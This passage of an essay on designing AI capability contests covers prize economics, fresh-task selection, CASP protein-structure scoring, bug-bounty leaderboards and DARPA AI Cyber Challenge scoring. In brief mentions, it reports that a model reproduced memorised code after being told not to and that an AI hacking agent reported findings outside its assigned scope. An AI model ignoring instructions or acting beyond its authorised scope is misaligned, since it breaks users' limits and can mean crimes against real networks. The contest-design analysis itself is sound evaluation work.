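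Better evidence comes from TopCoder, a company that runs programming contests. In *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011) studied its regular algorithm contests, only about a third of which paid cash. TopCoder's managers told them that performance hardly differed between contests with and without money. Entrants cared about their public skill rating, which companies such as Google and Microsoft used in recruitment, and the strongest took it personally when they lost.

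The managers added that this was truer now that programmers around the world knew the platform. A new contest has no such reputation, which is a good reason to attach it to an established event, as Palisade did, or to pay more. Authorship is another reward that costs the organiser little. *AI Competitions and Benchmarks* (2023) notes that scientific challenges often let participants co-author the resulting papers. That appeals to academics, though probably not to a startup that wants customers.

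In *AI Competitions and Benchmarks, Practical issues*, Richard, Blum and colleagues (2024) treat publicity, understanding entrants' motives and raising money as parts of organising a contest.

### What more rivals do to effort

Economists doubt the assumption, used in the calculations so far, that teams work equally hard however many others enter. They argue that each new rival lowers everyone else's chance of winning and so gives them less reason to try. Most of the older theory therefore favoured restricting entry, and Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani cite models in which the ideal number of competitors is just two. *Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving* (Terwiesch and Xu, 2008) models both the loss of effort and the benefit of extra draws, and the best size for a contest depends on which effect is larger.

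TopCoder's contests allowed a test of this. Several hundred programmers logged in for each event and had 75 minutes to solve three problems. TopCoder split them into virtual rooms of at most 20, gave every room in a division the same problems, and ranked people within their own room. Most rooms had 15 to 20 people. Room sizes varied for reasons unrelated to the problems, since entrants didn't arrive in multiples of 20 and some failed to turn up. Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani compared rooms that faced the same problem, using 9,661 observations, each of one room working on one problem.

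Each extra competitor lowered the room's average score by about 5 points, from a typical average of 283. The room's best score fell by only 0.9 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the extra chance of a high score roughly offset the loss of effort.

The result depended on the kind of problem. TopCoder's designers labelled each problem with the areas of knowledge it drew on, and about half belonged to a single area and could be solved by a standard method. One of these was to calculate how many overlapping playing cards are needed to build a bridge of a given length over the edge of a table, and 82% of the 264 submissions were correct. A problem about basketball strategy combined geometry, graph theory and other mathematics. Of the 338 people who opened it, 66 submitted a solution and 47 passed the tests.

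Each extra rival lowered the best score by 5.5 points on problems from a single area, but raised it by about 2.2 points on problems that combined areas. Although the gain is small, the difference between the two kinds of problem is statistically significant. A plausible explanation is that another entrant brings no new idea if everyone already knows the method. A contest on an emerging capability is usually closer to a problem that combines areas, which favours open entry.

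It is less clear that the numbers apply to contests in which teams build harnesses. A TopCoder entrant has already set aside the 75 minutes and can only change how hard they concentrate, while a team deciding whether to spend 17 hours or 500 on a harness can cut back far more when it sees a crowded field.

Average effort also doesn't show how entrants of different skill respond to a larger field. *Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers* corrects a claim in Terwiesch and Xu's model that every entrant reduces effort as the field grows. Highly skilled entrants may work harder, because a larger field is likely to contain a stronger runner-up. Entrants of middling skill get discouraged and work less, while the weakest barely change their effort because they had little chance of winning anyway.

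Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti (2015), in *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments*, studied 755 TopCoder contests with cash prizes, in which the company had randomly assigned 2,775 programmers to rooms. Most programmers did worse when they faced more rivals, but roughly the top 5% did better. Adding rivals can therefore help an organiser who cares only about the best result.

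They then fitted a model to the data and used it to simulate larger rooms. Going from 14 to 25 competitors lowered the average score by 41 points and raised the top score by 386, about 35 points for each added competitor. The second figure is unreliable because almost all the real rooms had between 16 and 20 people, so much of the range from 14 to 25 is extrapolated. The 2011 study, which looked directly at the best scores in real rooms, found no such gain. It scored the three problems separately and included contests without cash, but these differences seem too small to explain the different results. The safer conclusion from the two papers is that adding competitors did little harm to the best result and may have improved it.

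### One large prize or several

Theory gives no single answer on whether to offer one prize or several. *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests* (Moldovanu and Sela, 2001) models a contest in which entrants know their own ability but not their rivals', and the organiser wants as much effort as possible. If each additional hour of work is no more of a burden to an entrant than the last, the winner should get all the prize money. If each hour is more of a burden than the one before, as it is for someone who is getting tired or neglecting a job, several prizes may be better.

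Later models tend to support dividing the prize money among more contestants. *Performance-Maximizing Contests* (Olszewski and Siegel, 2017) finds that with many risk-averse contestants, the organiser should typically award numerous prizes that decline gradually with rank. *Choosing your own luck* describes a result by Fang, Noe and Strack in which making prizes more unequal reduces effort when each additional unit of effort is harder than the last. But these models mostly maximise effort or average performance, whereas a competition meant to draw out a capability needs one outstanding result, perhaps from an approach that usually fails.

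Graff Zivin and Lyons (2020) came closer to answering that question with an experiment, reported in *The Effects of Prize Structures on Innovative Performance*. They ran a weekend software contest in Mexico with the life-sciences company Thermo Fisher, giving entrants 54 hours to build something that would help small clinics get access to expensive medical equipment. The 132 entrants (39 teams and 93 individuals) signed up before they knew how the prize money would be divided. They then randomly assigned half of the entrants to compete for a single prize of $15,000 and the other half to compete for ten prizes that added up to the same amount, from $6,000 for first place down to $600 for each of the last six.

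About a third of the entrants in each half submitted something. Judges who didn't know which half an entry came from ranked single-prize entries almost 25% higher for novelty. They also ranked them about 15% higher overall, but that difference could easily have been chance. Teams were about 50% more likely to submit when there was one prize, while individuals were equally likely either way. Most participants said they preferred several prizes, so the prize structure entrants prefer isn't always the one that produces their best work.

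The experiment was small, with about 42 submissions (six judges read 21 each, and three judges read each submission). The two halves clearly differed on only one of the five judging criteria, novelty. But chance is a less likely explanation for that difference because Graff Zivin and Lyons had predicted it, reasoning that a single prize rewards gambling on an unusual idea.

Their contest took place only once, whereas an organiser who plans to run one every year needs entrants to return. Hofstetter, Zhang and Herrmann, in *The Hidden Pitfall of Innovation Prizes*, report that 65% of contributors to one online panel didn't return more than twice. *Successive Open Innovation Contests and Incentives*, which combines an online experiment with data from a contest platform, finds that people who win something are more likely to return and to put in more effort. Offering more prizes therefore improved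 both the average and the best entries in later contests. A single large prize suits a one-off attempt to find out whether something is possible, but an annual contest should spread the money more widely.

A bounty for a verified success can go entirely to the first contestant who succeeds or be split equally among all who do, according to Columbia Business School. If the first to succeed takes everything and the organiser announces the win, the other contestants have a reason to stop. If they do, the organiser will never learn whether the winner was lucky or whether ten teams could have done the same. Splitting the prize keeps the others working, although each success reduces the share that the next one earns.

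Organisers can also divide entrants into separate groups. Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti simulated splitting TopCoder's upper division into groups of similar ability. In the simulation, the top performers in each group scored higher because they had closer competition and a better chance of a prize. Palisade's AI tracks similarly let an AI team win money by beating other AI teams, even with 19 human teams ahead of it.

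### Entry costs and computing credits

Every team has costs before a prize contest, but only the winner is paid afterward. If seven equally good teams compete for a single $7,500 prize, each wins about $1,070 on average. A team that cared only about money would not spend more than that on entering.

Whether this is a problem depends on the tasks. Claude Code solved all of RAND's hacking challenges for less than $20 in total, so entering a contest with puzzles of that kind mainly takes people's time. But the cheapest of the GPT-6 Astra runs on ARC-AGI-3 listed earlier cost $17,332, more than twice Palisade's prize pool. Most independent teams can't enter a contest with tasks that expensive unless somebody pays for their computing.

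Computing credits pay for effort more directly than a bigger prize does. For $7,000, an organiser could give seven teams $1,000 each to spend on running models, and even the losers would have made a serious attempt. Some teams might take the credits and never submit anything, but an organiser can limit that risk by releasing a small amount at first and the rest once a team's harness has solved a practice challenge.

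Credits can also narrow the range of approaches. If an AI company sponsors the contest with credits that work only on its own models, most teams will use those models and get more similar results. By the earlier calculation, twenty teams whose scores correlate at 0.75 have a lower expected best score than five independent teams. Organizers may do better to offer credits from several companies, or cash, even if the total is smaller.

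An organiser who isn't trying to rank the teams can let them spend their own money on top of the credits, as long as the teams report how much they spent.

### Rules on sharing methods

Many scientific contests encourage participants to cooperate while they compete, which *AI Competitions and Benchmarks* calls "coopetition". Sharing helps weaker teams. Imperturbable needed only 17 hours because others had already shared good tools.

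When the aim is to find the best result, sharing methods during the contest can reduce the benefit of having many teams. The bell-curve model gives a rough estimate of the loss. Suppose twenty independent teams publish their methods halfway through, and copying raises the correlation between their scores from zero to 0.75. The expected gain from having twenty teams falls from 18.7 points to 9.3, so sharing improves the expected best score only if it raises the average team's score by more than 9.3 points, nearly one standard deviation. With five teams the threshold is 5.8 points. Sharing is therefore easiest to justify in a small contest, or in one where most teams are stuck on something that one of them has solved.

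Entrants have much less reason for secrecy after the deadline. If the winners publish their harness, other evaluators can check the result and use the same methods on the next model. An organiser can make publication a condition of the prize, as long as the rules say so before anyone enters.

That condition will put off companies whose harness is their product, and these may be the companies that stayed away from Palisade's contest. As a compromise, the organiser could pay a larger prize to winners who publish and a smaller one to those who only show it their logs in private. The organiser would still learn what the system can do, but outsiders would have to trust the organiser's account of how the winner did it.

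## Choosing tasks nobody has seen

Prizes and computing credits attract teams, but what the organiser learns depends on the tasks. The organiser has to define the capability the contest tests, collect tasks that require it, make sure no entrant has seen them before, and find out how hard they are.

### From a capability to a sample of tasks

An organiser needs a description of the skill that is narrow enough to decide which tasks belong in the contest, such as "finding flaws in a web application without seeing its source code" rather than "hacking". The next step is to list the situations that the description covers and take tasks from each. Leaving out a whole kind of task can greatly change the result. Palisade's agent, for example, did far worse once most of the puzzles were on remote machines.

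Organisers often have to use whatever tasks are available. In 2024 CASP, a contest in predicting the shapes of proteins and related molecules, tested how well programs predict the way drug-like molecules attach to proteins. Two pharmaceutical companies supplied the 228 cases, all of which involved improving a compound against a well-studied protein. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025) warn in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* that this is much easier than fitting newly discovered molecules to new targets. A good score on these cases is therefore weak evidence that a program could help find a new class of drug.

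A task should also be hard to solve without the capability being measured. In *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng et al., 2026), AI coding agents predicted protein structures. They did reasonably well when they could search databases of known sequences and structures, and much worse when they couldn't. Finding a known relative of a protein and adapting its shape is a useful skill, but an organiser testing whether agents can work out a shape from the sequence alone has to remove the databases.

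### Ways to keep tasks new

Telling entrants not to use memorised answers doesn't work reliably. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* describes tests in which Z.ai's GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after testers told it not to. Organisers therefore need tasks whose answers the model cannot have memorised.

The most direct method is to write new tasks. A Security, an Israeli company, did this in November 2026 with a program that generates web applications, plants flaws in them and adds realistic defences such as firewalls. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*, no model could have trained on the test sites because the company made them for the test. Answers are easy to check because the company knows where the flaws are. But planted flaws may not resemble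 those programmers introduce by accident. The generator is also open source, so future models could train on thousands of its sites and learn its patterns, even if every site in the next contest is new.

Using real, recently fixed flaws is a compromise that takes little work. In *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini gave eight models the code of Fider, an application for collecting user feedback, and counted how many of 15 known flaws each one found. Fider's maintainers had published the repairs after the models' stated training cut-off dates, and the models had no internet access. But two companies that build AI security tools had reported the flaws, so the sample is tilted towards flaws that AI tools can find. It will also be useless for models with later cut-off dates.

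The organiser can instead ask questions whose answers are unpublished or unknown. Forecasting contests do this with future events. In AIntibody, an antibody design contest, nobody could look up how well a new antibody would bind, so the organisers made and tested the entries in a laboratory. Aureka (2026), the company that won the main task, reports that 29 organisations took part and that the organisers tested 511 antibodies. However, the target was part of the coronavirus spike protein, one of the most studied proteins in the world. Aureka argues that so much public data makes the test harder, because a model can stand out only if it has learned how antibodies bind. The data could just as well make the test easier, since a model may only need to vary a known antibody that already binds well.

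The remaining option is to test entrants on real systems. Pwn2Own, a contest run by Trend Micro (2026), invites researchers to break into widely used software and hardware. The tasks are realistic, but outsiders can't see the details of each flaw until its disclosure period ends.

| Source of tasks | Realism | Fairness | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freshly written | Limited by the author's idea of the problem | Good, since everyone gets the same tasks at once | Easy, once somebody has confirmed that each task can be solved |
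| Recently fixed real flaws | Good, though limited to flaws that somebody has already found | Good only among models whose training ended before the repairs came out | Easy, against the published repairs |
| Unpublished or unknown answers | Good, though the organiser can't always choose the questions | Good, unless an entrant has inside knowledge | Slow, sometimes expensive, and limited by errors in the measured answer |
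| Live targets | Best | Poor, because entrants attack different systems with different effort | Case by case, often by the owner of the system |

Any of these can be combined with a hidden test set, which keeps tasks secret but doesn't make old ones new.

### Setting the difficulty

A task separates two entrants when one solves it and the other fails. If a fraction *p* of a large field solve the task, the chance that it separates two entrants picked at random is about 2*p*(1 − *p*). This chance is highest, at 50%, when half the entrants solve the task, and it is zero when all or none of them do.

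The trouble is that *p* changes between the pilot and the contest. CAISI, a US government centre that evaluates AI models, compares models on a scale on which 400 points correspond to a tenfold increase in the odds of solving a task, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The following table applies one such increase to tasks of different difficulty:

| Solve rate in the pilot | Chance of separating two entrants | Solve rate after a tenfold rise in odds | Chance of separating two entrants |
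|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 80% | 32% | 98% | 5% |
| 50% | 50% | 91% | 17% |
| 10% | 18% | 53% | 50% |
| 1% | 2% | 9% | 17% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A tenfold rise in the odds of success is plausible. The success rate on OpenAI's CTF challenges went from 27% to 76% in three months of 2025, which is an almost ninefold rise in the odds. Tasks that half of the older systems could solve would have lost about two-thirds of their power to separate entrants. Palisade made roughly this mistake when it used an older agent to set the difficulty of AI vs. Humans.

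Even with fresh tasks, a test can be too small to show which model is best. In A Security's test, each site had 14 flaws. The top-scoring model found 13 of them (93%) in each run, and the next two found 12 (86%). With only three runs per model, that difference is too small to say which is better.

The organiser should therefore choose mostly tasks that current systems usually fail, and keep some that no system solved in the pilot, because zero successes may only mean that the pilot was short. A system with a 10% chance of solving a task on each run will fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time. The competition needs only a few easy tasks, which are useful because an entrant that fails them probably has a broken harness.

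### Piloting

A task that no system solves may be broken. Before the contest, somebody who didn't write the task should solve it using only the materials that entrants will get. Somebody else should try to get the answer without doing the intended work. Turtayev and colleagues told a model to submit flags straight away, and this worked on nine challenges. The same check takes minutes and exposes both leaked answers and carelessly designed puzzles.

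The organiser should pilot the tasks on the strongest available system, as close to the contest as possible, and keep harder tasks in reserve to swap in. Sending tasks to a commercial model risks a leak, so the organiser can run most of the pilot on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines, and use only a sample on commercial ones.

Organisers can also pilot whole categories. In 2022, CASP ran small trials of categories for RNA structures, drug-like molecules and molecules with several shapes before expanding them. But its organisers cannot pilot individual tasks in the usual way, because the answers often don't exist yet when the contest begins.

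### How CASP works

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Laboratories can read the sequence cheaply, but finding the shape by experiment may take years. By the early 1990s, several groups claimed they could predict the shape from the sequence. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021) explain in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* that some of these successes may have involved proteins whose shapes the predictors already knew. *Assessment of Pharmaceutical Protein–Ligand Pose and Affinity Predictions in CASP16* points out that even careful researchers risk steering a method towards a known answer.

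John Moult of the University of Maryland and others started CASP in 1994 to remove that risk, and have held it every two years since. Laboratories that have just solved a structure, or expect to solve one soon, give the organisers the protein's sequence but withhold its shape. The organisers publish the sequences, and teams typically have three weeks to return their predictions, according to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*. For the 2024 round, 56 laboratory groups in 15 countries provided 101 targets.

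The organisers then give the predictions and the experimental structures to independent assessors, who know the teams only by number. Assessors may not compete in the category they judge. The rules of the 2026 round forbid participants to contact them (Protein Structure Prediction Center, *17th Community Wide Experiment on the Critical Assessment of Techniques for Protein*, 2026). Teams must also describe their methods to be given a talk at the conference or recognised by the assessors.

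Under this arrangement, the organisers depend on what laboratories happen to be working on. They can ask for certain kinds of target, as they did for 2026, but can't order them. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* notes that CASP's targets are on average harder than a randomly chosen new structure. That is good for comparing methods, but it means that CASP scores understate how well a program does on ordinary proteins.

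### The GDT_TS score

CASP's best-known score is GDT_TS, short for global distance test, total score. The assessor's software lays the predicted structure over the experimental one and measures how far apart the two positions of each amino acid are, using one particular carbon atom in each. Distances are in ångströms (Å), or ten-billionths of a metre. If *P*ₙ is the percentage of amino acids that lie within *n* Å of their true position, then

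GDT_TS = (*P*₁ + *P*₂ + *P*₄ + *P*₈) / 4

Suppose a protein has 100 amino acids, and a prediction puts 40 of them within 1 Å, 65 within 2 Å, 85 within 4 Å and 95 within 8 Å. Its score is (40 + 65 + 85 + 95) / 4, or about 71. Lupas and colleagues give a rough guide to the scale:

| GDT_TS | What the prediction is like |
|---|---|
| About 20 | Largely random |
| About 50 | Right overall arrangement |
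| About 70 | Accurate both overall and locally |
| Above 80 | More and more of the details right |
| Above 95 | As accurate as a model built from experimental data |

A more familiar measure, the root-mean-square deviation, squares the distances before averaging them, so a few large errors can dominate the result. If a prediction places 90 of the 100 amino acids within half an ångström and leaves a loose tail of ten about 30 Å away, its root-mean-square deviation is 9.5 Å. A prediction with every amino acid 9.5 Å out of place would have the same deviation. But the first has a GDT_TS of 90, while the second would score near the bottom of the scale. Biologists would find the first very useful, so GDT_TS is the better choice here.

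### AlphaFold 2 and the rounds before it

In the first CASP, predictions for proteins with no known relatives were essentially random. After the second, one assessor joked that "failure can no longer be guaranteed". Scores rose until about 2002 and then barely changed until 2016. In 2018 several leading groups used neural networks to estimate distances within each protein, and the best scores on hard targets rose from around 40 to over 60. AlphaFold, from Google's sister company DeepMind, came first that year but had the best prediction for only about a third of the targets.

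In 2020 its successor, AlphaFold 2, reached a median GDT_TS of 92.4. On the hardest targets it usually scored above 80, while the next-best predictions were below 60. The other groups had the same targets and did no better on the hardest ones than the leaders of 2018, so easier targets can't explain the jump.

CASP's assessors rank groups by how far they stand above the average entry, in standard deviations added up over the targets. By that measure AlphaFold 2 scored 244.0 and the runner-up 92.1, according to *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*. The ratio of 2.6 shows how unusual AlphaFold 2 was among the entrants of 2020, but only the 92.4 shows how accurate it was.

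The predictions were so good that one assessor remarked, before anyone knew whose they were, that the group must be close to solving the problem or cheating. Lupas and his colleagues could test this with a protein from the membrane of a microbe. They had X-ray measurements of it but had failed for almost ten years to work out its structure, a task that is much easier with a good approximate model to start from. The organisers made the protein a target, and no laboratory could have leaked the answer because nobody had it. Lupas's group solved the structure readily with AlphaFold 2's prediction, while the other groups' models had too many local errors to serve as good starting points.

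For the same target, Lupas and colleagues found that 12 of the 20 highest-ranking groups had submitted the output of one public prediction server, tFold, as their best answer, a few of them with small changes. The organisers therefore got roughly one independent attempt from those 12 groups.

### What CASP measures now

AlphaFold 2 made CASP's original task too easy. Average accuracy on single proteins rose slightly in 2022 and hardly at all in 2024. Kryshtafovych and colleagues attribute this to the limits of the experiments, because for most proteins, predictions already agree with the measured structure about as closely as measurement uncertainty allows. For three targets in 2024, an assessor could use the predictions to suggest corrections to the experimental structures. Large proteins are the main exception. Of the 21 proteins or parts of proteins on which nobody scored 90, 18 came from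 targets with at least 500 amino acids.

The other categories had more room:

| Category in 2024 | Result |
|---|---|
| Complexes of several proteins | Leading groups predicted slightly more than half to high accuracy |
| Antibodies bound to their targets | Poor scores on three of eight |
| RNA | Almost always poor without a related structure to copy from |
| Drug-like molecules on proteins | AlphaFold 3's median error was just over 1 Å, with many large misses |
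| Molecules with several shapes | High accuracy on previously unknown shapes for one target of ten |

The figure for complexes comes from *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*, and the others from Kryshtafovych and colleagues.

Scores on complexes were somewhat higher than in 2022, but the assessors thought the targets might have been slightly easier. CASP partly corrects for differences in difficulty by running older programs on the new targets. A public server running AlphaFold 2 had the same median score on single proteins in 2024 as AlphaFold 3, but it scored over ten points lower on seven targets, so AlphaFold 3's advantage was that it had fewer bad failures.

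The organisers have also made some tasks harder by giving out less information. Until 2024 they told teams how many copies of each protein a complex contained, which a working biologist may not know. Now teams first predict the complex without this number and then again with it. In the second stage they also receive thousands of ready-made candidate models, which help groups that can't generate their own. The organisers also asked teams to pick the best of these candidates, but for some single proteins the candidates were all about equally good. Kryshtafovych and colleagues left those targets out when they compared the methods because, like a puzzle that everyone solves, they couldn't show which methods were better.

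For CASP17, the 2026 round, the organisers chose categories in which neural networks had done badly. They gave antibody complexes their own category and planned to focus the protein targets on membrane proteins, very large proteins and proteins with few known relatives. The Protein Structure Prediction Center counted 269 registered groups.

Early news of the results came from the winners' side. *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (毛 and 杨, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, lists first places for a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin, including those for single proteins and antibody complexes. The team's system runs several prediction programs in parallel and selects among their results. Because the report gives ranks but no accuracy scores, readers can't tell from it whether the team has largely solved the prediction of antibody complexes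 or just failed slightly less often than the other teams.

### Bug-bounty leaderboards

HackerOne runs bug bounties for other organisations and ranks the people and companies who report flaws. Makers of AI hacking tools have started to treat the rankings as a contest. Entrants choose their own targets, whereas CASP's organisers at least know which proteins everyone worked on.

The Israeli startup Tenzai finished first in a hacking competition in the third quarter of 2026. Metz's *A hacking competition shows the power of China's approach to AI* describes a three-month race to find flaws in networks run by government agencies, banks, hotels and airlines. Tenzai told reporters that it had used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, according to SBS's *중 개방형 AI모델 쓴 보안업체, 해커 경쟁서 1위*. The result attracted attention because anyone can download and adapt such a model, whereas leading American companies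 control how customers use theirs.

The ranking counts reputation, which hackers earn through their reports. HACKBOX's *HackerOne Releases Q4 Rankings* (2026), a press release from a company that claimed first place at the end of 2025, describes the ranking as a mixture of flaws discovered, quality of reports and overall engagement, so it partly measures how much an entrant does. Suppose one company tests 500 systems and finds 50 flaws, and another tests 20 and finds 30. The first will probably rank higher, although the second finds fifteen times as many flaws per system.

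There are also many rankings. FireCompass (2026), another vendor, explains that the boards reset every quarter, change daily, and can be filtered by country and type of target. In July 2026 it ranked first among newcomers and second for reputation from critical flaws. Shinobi (2026) said it led a business board on 10 August, midway through the quarter that Tenzai won. These claims can all be true, so a reader needs to know which board a company led and on what date.

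### Checking reports on live systems

An entrant who finds a flaw in a bank's website has no flag to submit, so they send a report. The bank, or someone working for it, tries to reproduce the problem and decides whether it matters. Two banks may judge the same flaw differently. Banks usually don't want to publish the details, so outsiders can't check their decisions.

Serious entrants filter their findings before submitting them. The company XBOW reached the top of HackerOne's US ranking in 2025, having reported 285 flaws. NYU Tandon's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* quotes Brendan Dolan-Gavitt of XBOW warning against trusting a language model that claims to have found a flaw. XBOW confirms findings with ordinary programs that give the same verdict every time, and Al-Sibai reports in *AI Seizes Top Spot on Leaderboard for White Hat Hackers* that people also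 vetted them. XBOW's rank therefore reflects the combined work of its AI system, checking software and staff.

Every organisation on HackerOne sets its own scope, meaning the systems that outsiders may attack and the kinds of flaw it will accept. An entrant who is good at finding neglected systems can beat one with a better model. Agents can also go out of scope, which is harmless on a test site but may be a crime on a real network. In A Security's test, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found the most flaws, but it also reported findings outside its assignment on at least 4.5% of the leads it followed, compared with under 2.5% for the other models.

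Effort varies just as much. FireCompass put its computing budget at about $5,000 a month, but a competitor could spend ten times that without the rankings showing it. Engineering matters too. PentesterLab (2026) describes a bug-hunting program that began to reach many of its most valuable flaws only once it could reliably stay logged in to the sites it was testing.

Tenzai's win is good evidence that a skilled company can use an open-weight model to find many real flaws in live systems. But we can't infer much from it about whether GLM-5.2 is better than its closed rivals, because Tenzai's software, staff and choice of targets also contributed. CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on new programming tasks that CAISI had written itself. The two results don't conflict, because programming and bug hunting are different skills.

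An organiser could make a live contest fairer by giving every entrant the same list of consenting organisations, the same dates and the same budget. But once one team reports a flaw and its owner repairs it, the other teams can no longer find it. To give every team an equal chance, owners would have to leave known flaws open until the contest ended, and few banks would agree to that.

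## Scoring solved tasks in the DARPA AI Cyber Challenge

The organiser has to decide whether to count every solved task equally, which rewards a team that can handle many of the tasks, or to give more points for harder tasks, which rewards a team that can do something unusual. Suppose that in a capture-the-flag contest, team A solves four 100-point challenges and team B solves one 500-point challenge. A wins by four to one if every challenge counts equally, but B wins by 500 points to 400 if harder challenges are worth more.

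An organiser who sets points for difficulty in advance has to judge how hard each challenge is, and a 500-point challenge may turn out to have a shortcut. The organiser can instead divide a fixed pool among all the teams that solve a challenge, so that 500 points become 100 each if five teams succeed. But then a team's score depends on who else entered, so it can't be compared with a score from another year. With either method, organisers should publish which teams solved which challenges, so that readers can count the solved challenges themselves.

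An organiser can use speed to break ties or award fewer points for later solutions. Reducing points over time makes sense if delay does harm in real use, as it does when a flaw stays open to attack. But it also lowers the score of a system that solves the task slowly, which is a drawback if the organiser wants to know whether the task is possible.

Partial credit shows how far the unsuccessful teams got. Without it, a system that finds flaws but can't repair them scores the same as one that finds nothing.

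Penalties for wrong answers discourage guessing. On a question with *k* options, a random guess has a 1 in *k* chance of being right, so deducting 1/(*k* − 1) of a point for each wrong answer makes guessing worth nothing on average. Most technical tasks have no list of options, and competitions usually penalize wrong answers to them because someone has to spend time checking each one.

### Six days without human help

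DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge rewarded speed, gave partial credit and penalised errors, but it didn't give more points for harder flaws. It ran from 2023 to 2025 as a successor to the agency's Cyber Grand Challenge of 2016. Each team built a cyber reasoning system, a program that finds software flaws, proves they exist and repairs them without human help. A semifinal in August 2024 cut the field from 42 teams to seven.

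According to Zhang and colleagues, the seven systems in the final ran for about 143 hours. Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second, says the rules prohibited human interaction. Each team had $85,000 to spend on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. No team used up either budget. The winner, Team Atlanta, came closest, spending 87% of its cloud budget and 59% of its language model budget.

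The organisers planted flaws in real open-source projects, such as the network analyser Wireshark. Every system received its own copy, so one team's repair didn't remove the flaw for everyone else, as it would in a bug bounty. To avoid contamination, the organisers wrote most of the flaws by hand, modelling them on old ones. The 48 scored challenges contained 63 planted flaws, 40 in C code and 23 in Java. In 16 challenges, the flaws could be anywhere in the project. In the other 32, the system was given a recent change to the code and had to find what that change had broken or exposed.

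Flaws that nobody had planted also counted. DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) defines a flaw as anything that lets an input crash the software through one of the test programs supplied with the challenge. This made scoring easy to automate because a crash either happens or doesn't. But a flaw that never produced a crash earned no points, even if an attacker could have used it.

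### Points for proofs, patches, reports and bundles

A system could submit four kinds of work:

| Submission | What it contains | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of vulnerability | An input that triggers the flaw | 1 to 2 |
| Patch | A change to the code that removes the flaw and keeps the software working | 3 to 6 |
| Report assessment | A verdict on whether a bug report from another tool is right | 0.5 to 1 |
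| Bundle | A statement of which proof, patch and report concern the same flaw | −7 to 7 |

The organisers set these values by asking how much of a developer's time each submission would save or waste. A patch saves more time than a proof because it fixes the problem rather than only showing that it exists. A correct bundle saves developers a lot of sorting, but with an incorrect one they waste time looking in the wrong place.

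A correct bundle was worth half the combined points of its proof and patch, plus 1 for linking the proof to a report and 2 for linking the patch to one. The maximum was 4 points for a flaw without a report and 7 for a flaw with one. If any link was wrong, the system lost the points instead of gaining them.

DARPA (2025) says that patching had three times the weight of finding, but the points for bundling a proof with its patch made the difference larger. A system that immediately proved that a flaw existed got 2 points. If it also patched the flaw immediately and bundled the two, it got 2 + 6 + 4 = 12. These weights suit a contest about helping developers. An organiser who wanted to know how well AI systems can attack software should give proofs much more weight.

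A patch had to withstand every proof that any team or the organisers had produced for the flaw. Trail of Bits' *Kicking off AIxCC's Finals with Buttercup* (2025) explains that this rule was meant to reward patches that repair the underlying fault instead of blocking one particular input. The rule also made a team's patch score depend partly on its rivals. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025) points out that a team with good proofs could lower its rivals' accuracy by invalidating their patches.

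### Speed and accuracy

Proofs, patches and report assessments lost value steadily until the deadline, when they were worth half:

points = weight × (0.5 + time remaining / (2 × total time))

The weight was 2 for a proof, 6 for a patch and 1 for an assessment. Systems had twelve hours to search a whole project and six to examine a change. If a system examining a change submitted a proof after one hour and a patch after three, the proof would earn 2 × (0.5 + 5/12) = 1.83 points and the patch would earn 6 × (0.5 + 3/12) = 4.5. Bundling them would add half their sum, or 3.17, for a total of 9.5.

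The organisers then multiplied the total for each challenge by an accuracy multiplier. The scoring appendix in Zhang and colleagues gives it as

AM = 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴

where *r* is the share of the system's counted submissions on that challenge that were accurate.

| Accuracy rate *r* | Multiplier | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9999 | 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 0.9375 | 6.25% |
| 0.4 | 0.8704 | 12.96% |

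In the example, one bad patch alongside the three correct submissions would lower the score from 9.5 to 9.46, and nine would lower it to 6.5. A team could take some risks with little penalty, but many bad submissions to the same challenge would sharply reduce its score.

Teams weren't penalised for repeating a correct proof, since extra proofs help to test patches. A patch that stopped the crash but failed the tests of the software's normal functions counted neither for nor against them, because the systems didn't always have those tests. But the organisers picked the smallest set of patches that repaired all the flaws a team had dealt with, and counted any surplus patches as inaccurate.

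The formula did little to discourage guessing on report assessments. For a system that had earned 12 points on a challenge from three correct submissions, a right verdict would add at most 1 point and a wrong one would subtract about 0.05, so guessing at random would raise its score on average. Yet Trail of Bits assessed only one of the 13 reports, because its system answered only when it had a matching proof. The team 42-b3yond-6ug assessed all 13 and got ten right.

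Shellphish was probably too careful as well. Its system held patches back for at least an hour to submit the best ones, and all 11 of its counted patches were accurate. But an hour's delay lowered each patch's score by a quarter of a point in a twelve-hour challenge and half a point in a six-hour one. Accuracy of 90% would have barely lowered the multiplier.

### The final scores

The slides from the award ceremony, Carney's *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, break down each team's score:

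| Team | Proofs | Patches | Reports | Bundles | Accuracy penalty | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 79.7 | 171.1 | 6.0 | 136.4 | −0.4 | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | 52.5 | 101.2 | 1.0 | 65.3 | −0.6 | 219.4 |
| Theori | 58.1 | 110.3 | 5.0 | 53.6 | −16.3 | 210.7 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 54.8 | 77.6 | 6.5 | 28.3 | −13.5 | 153.7 |
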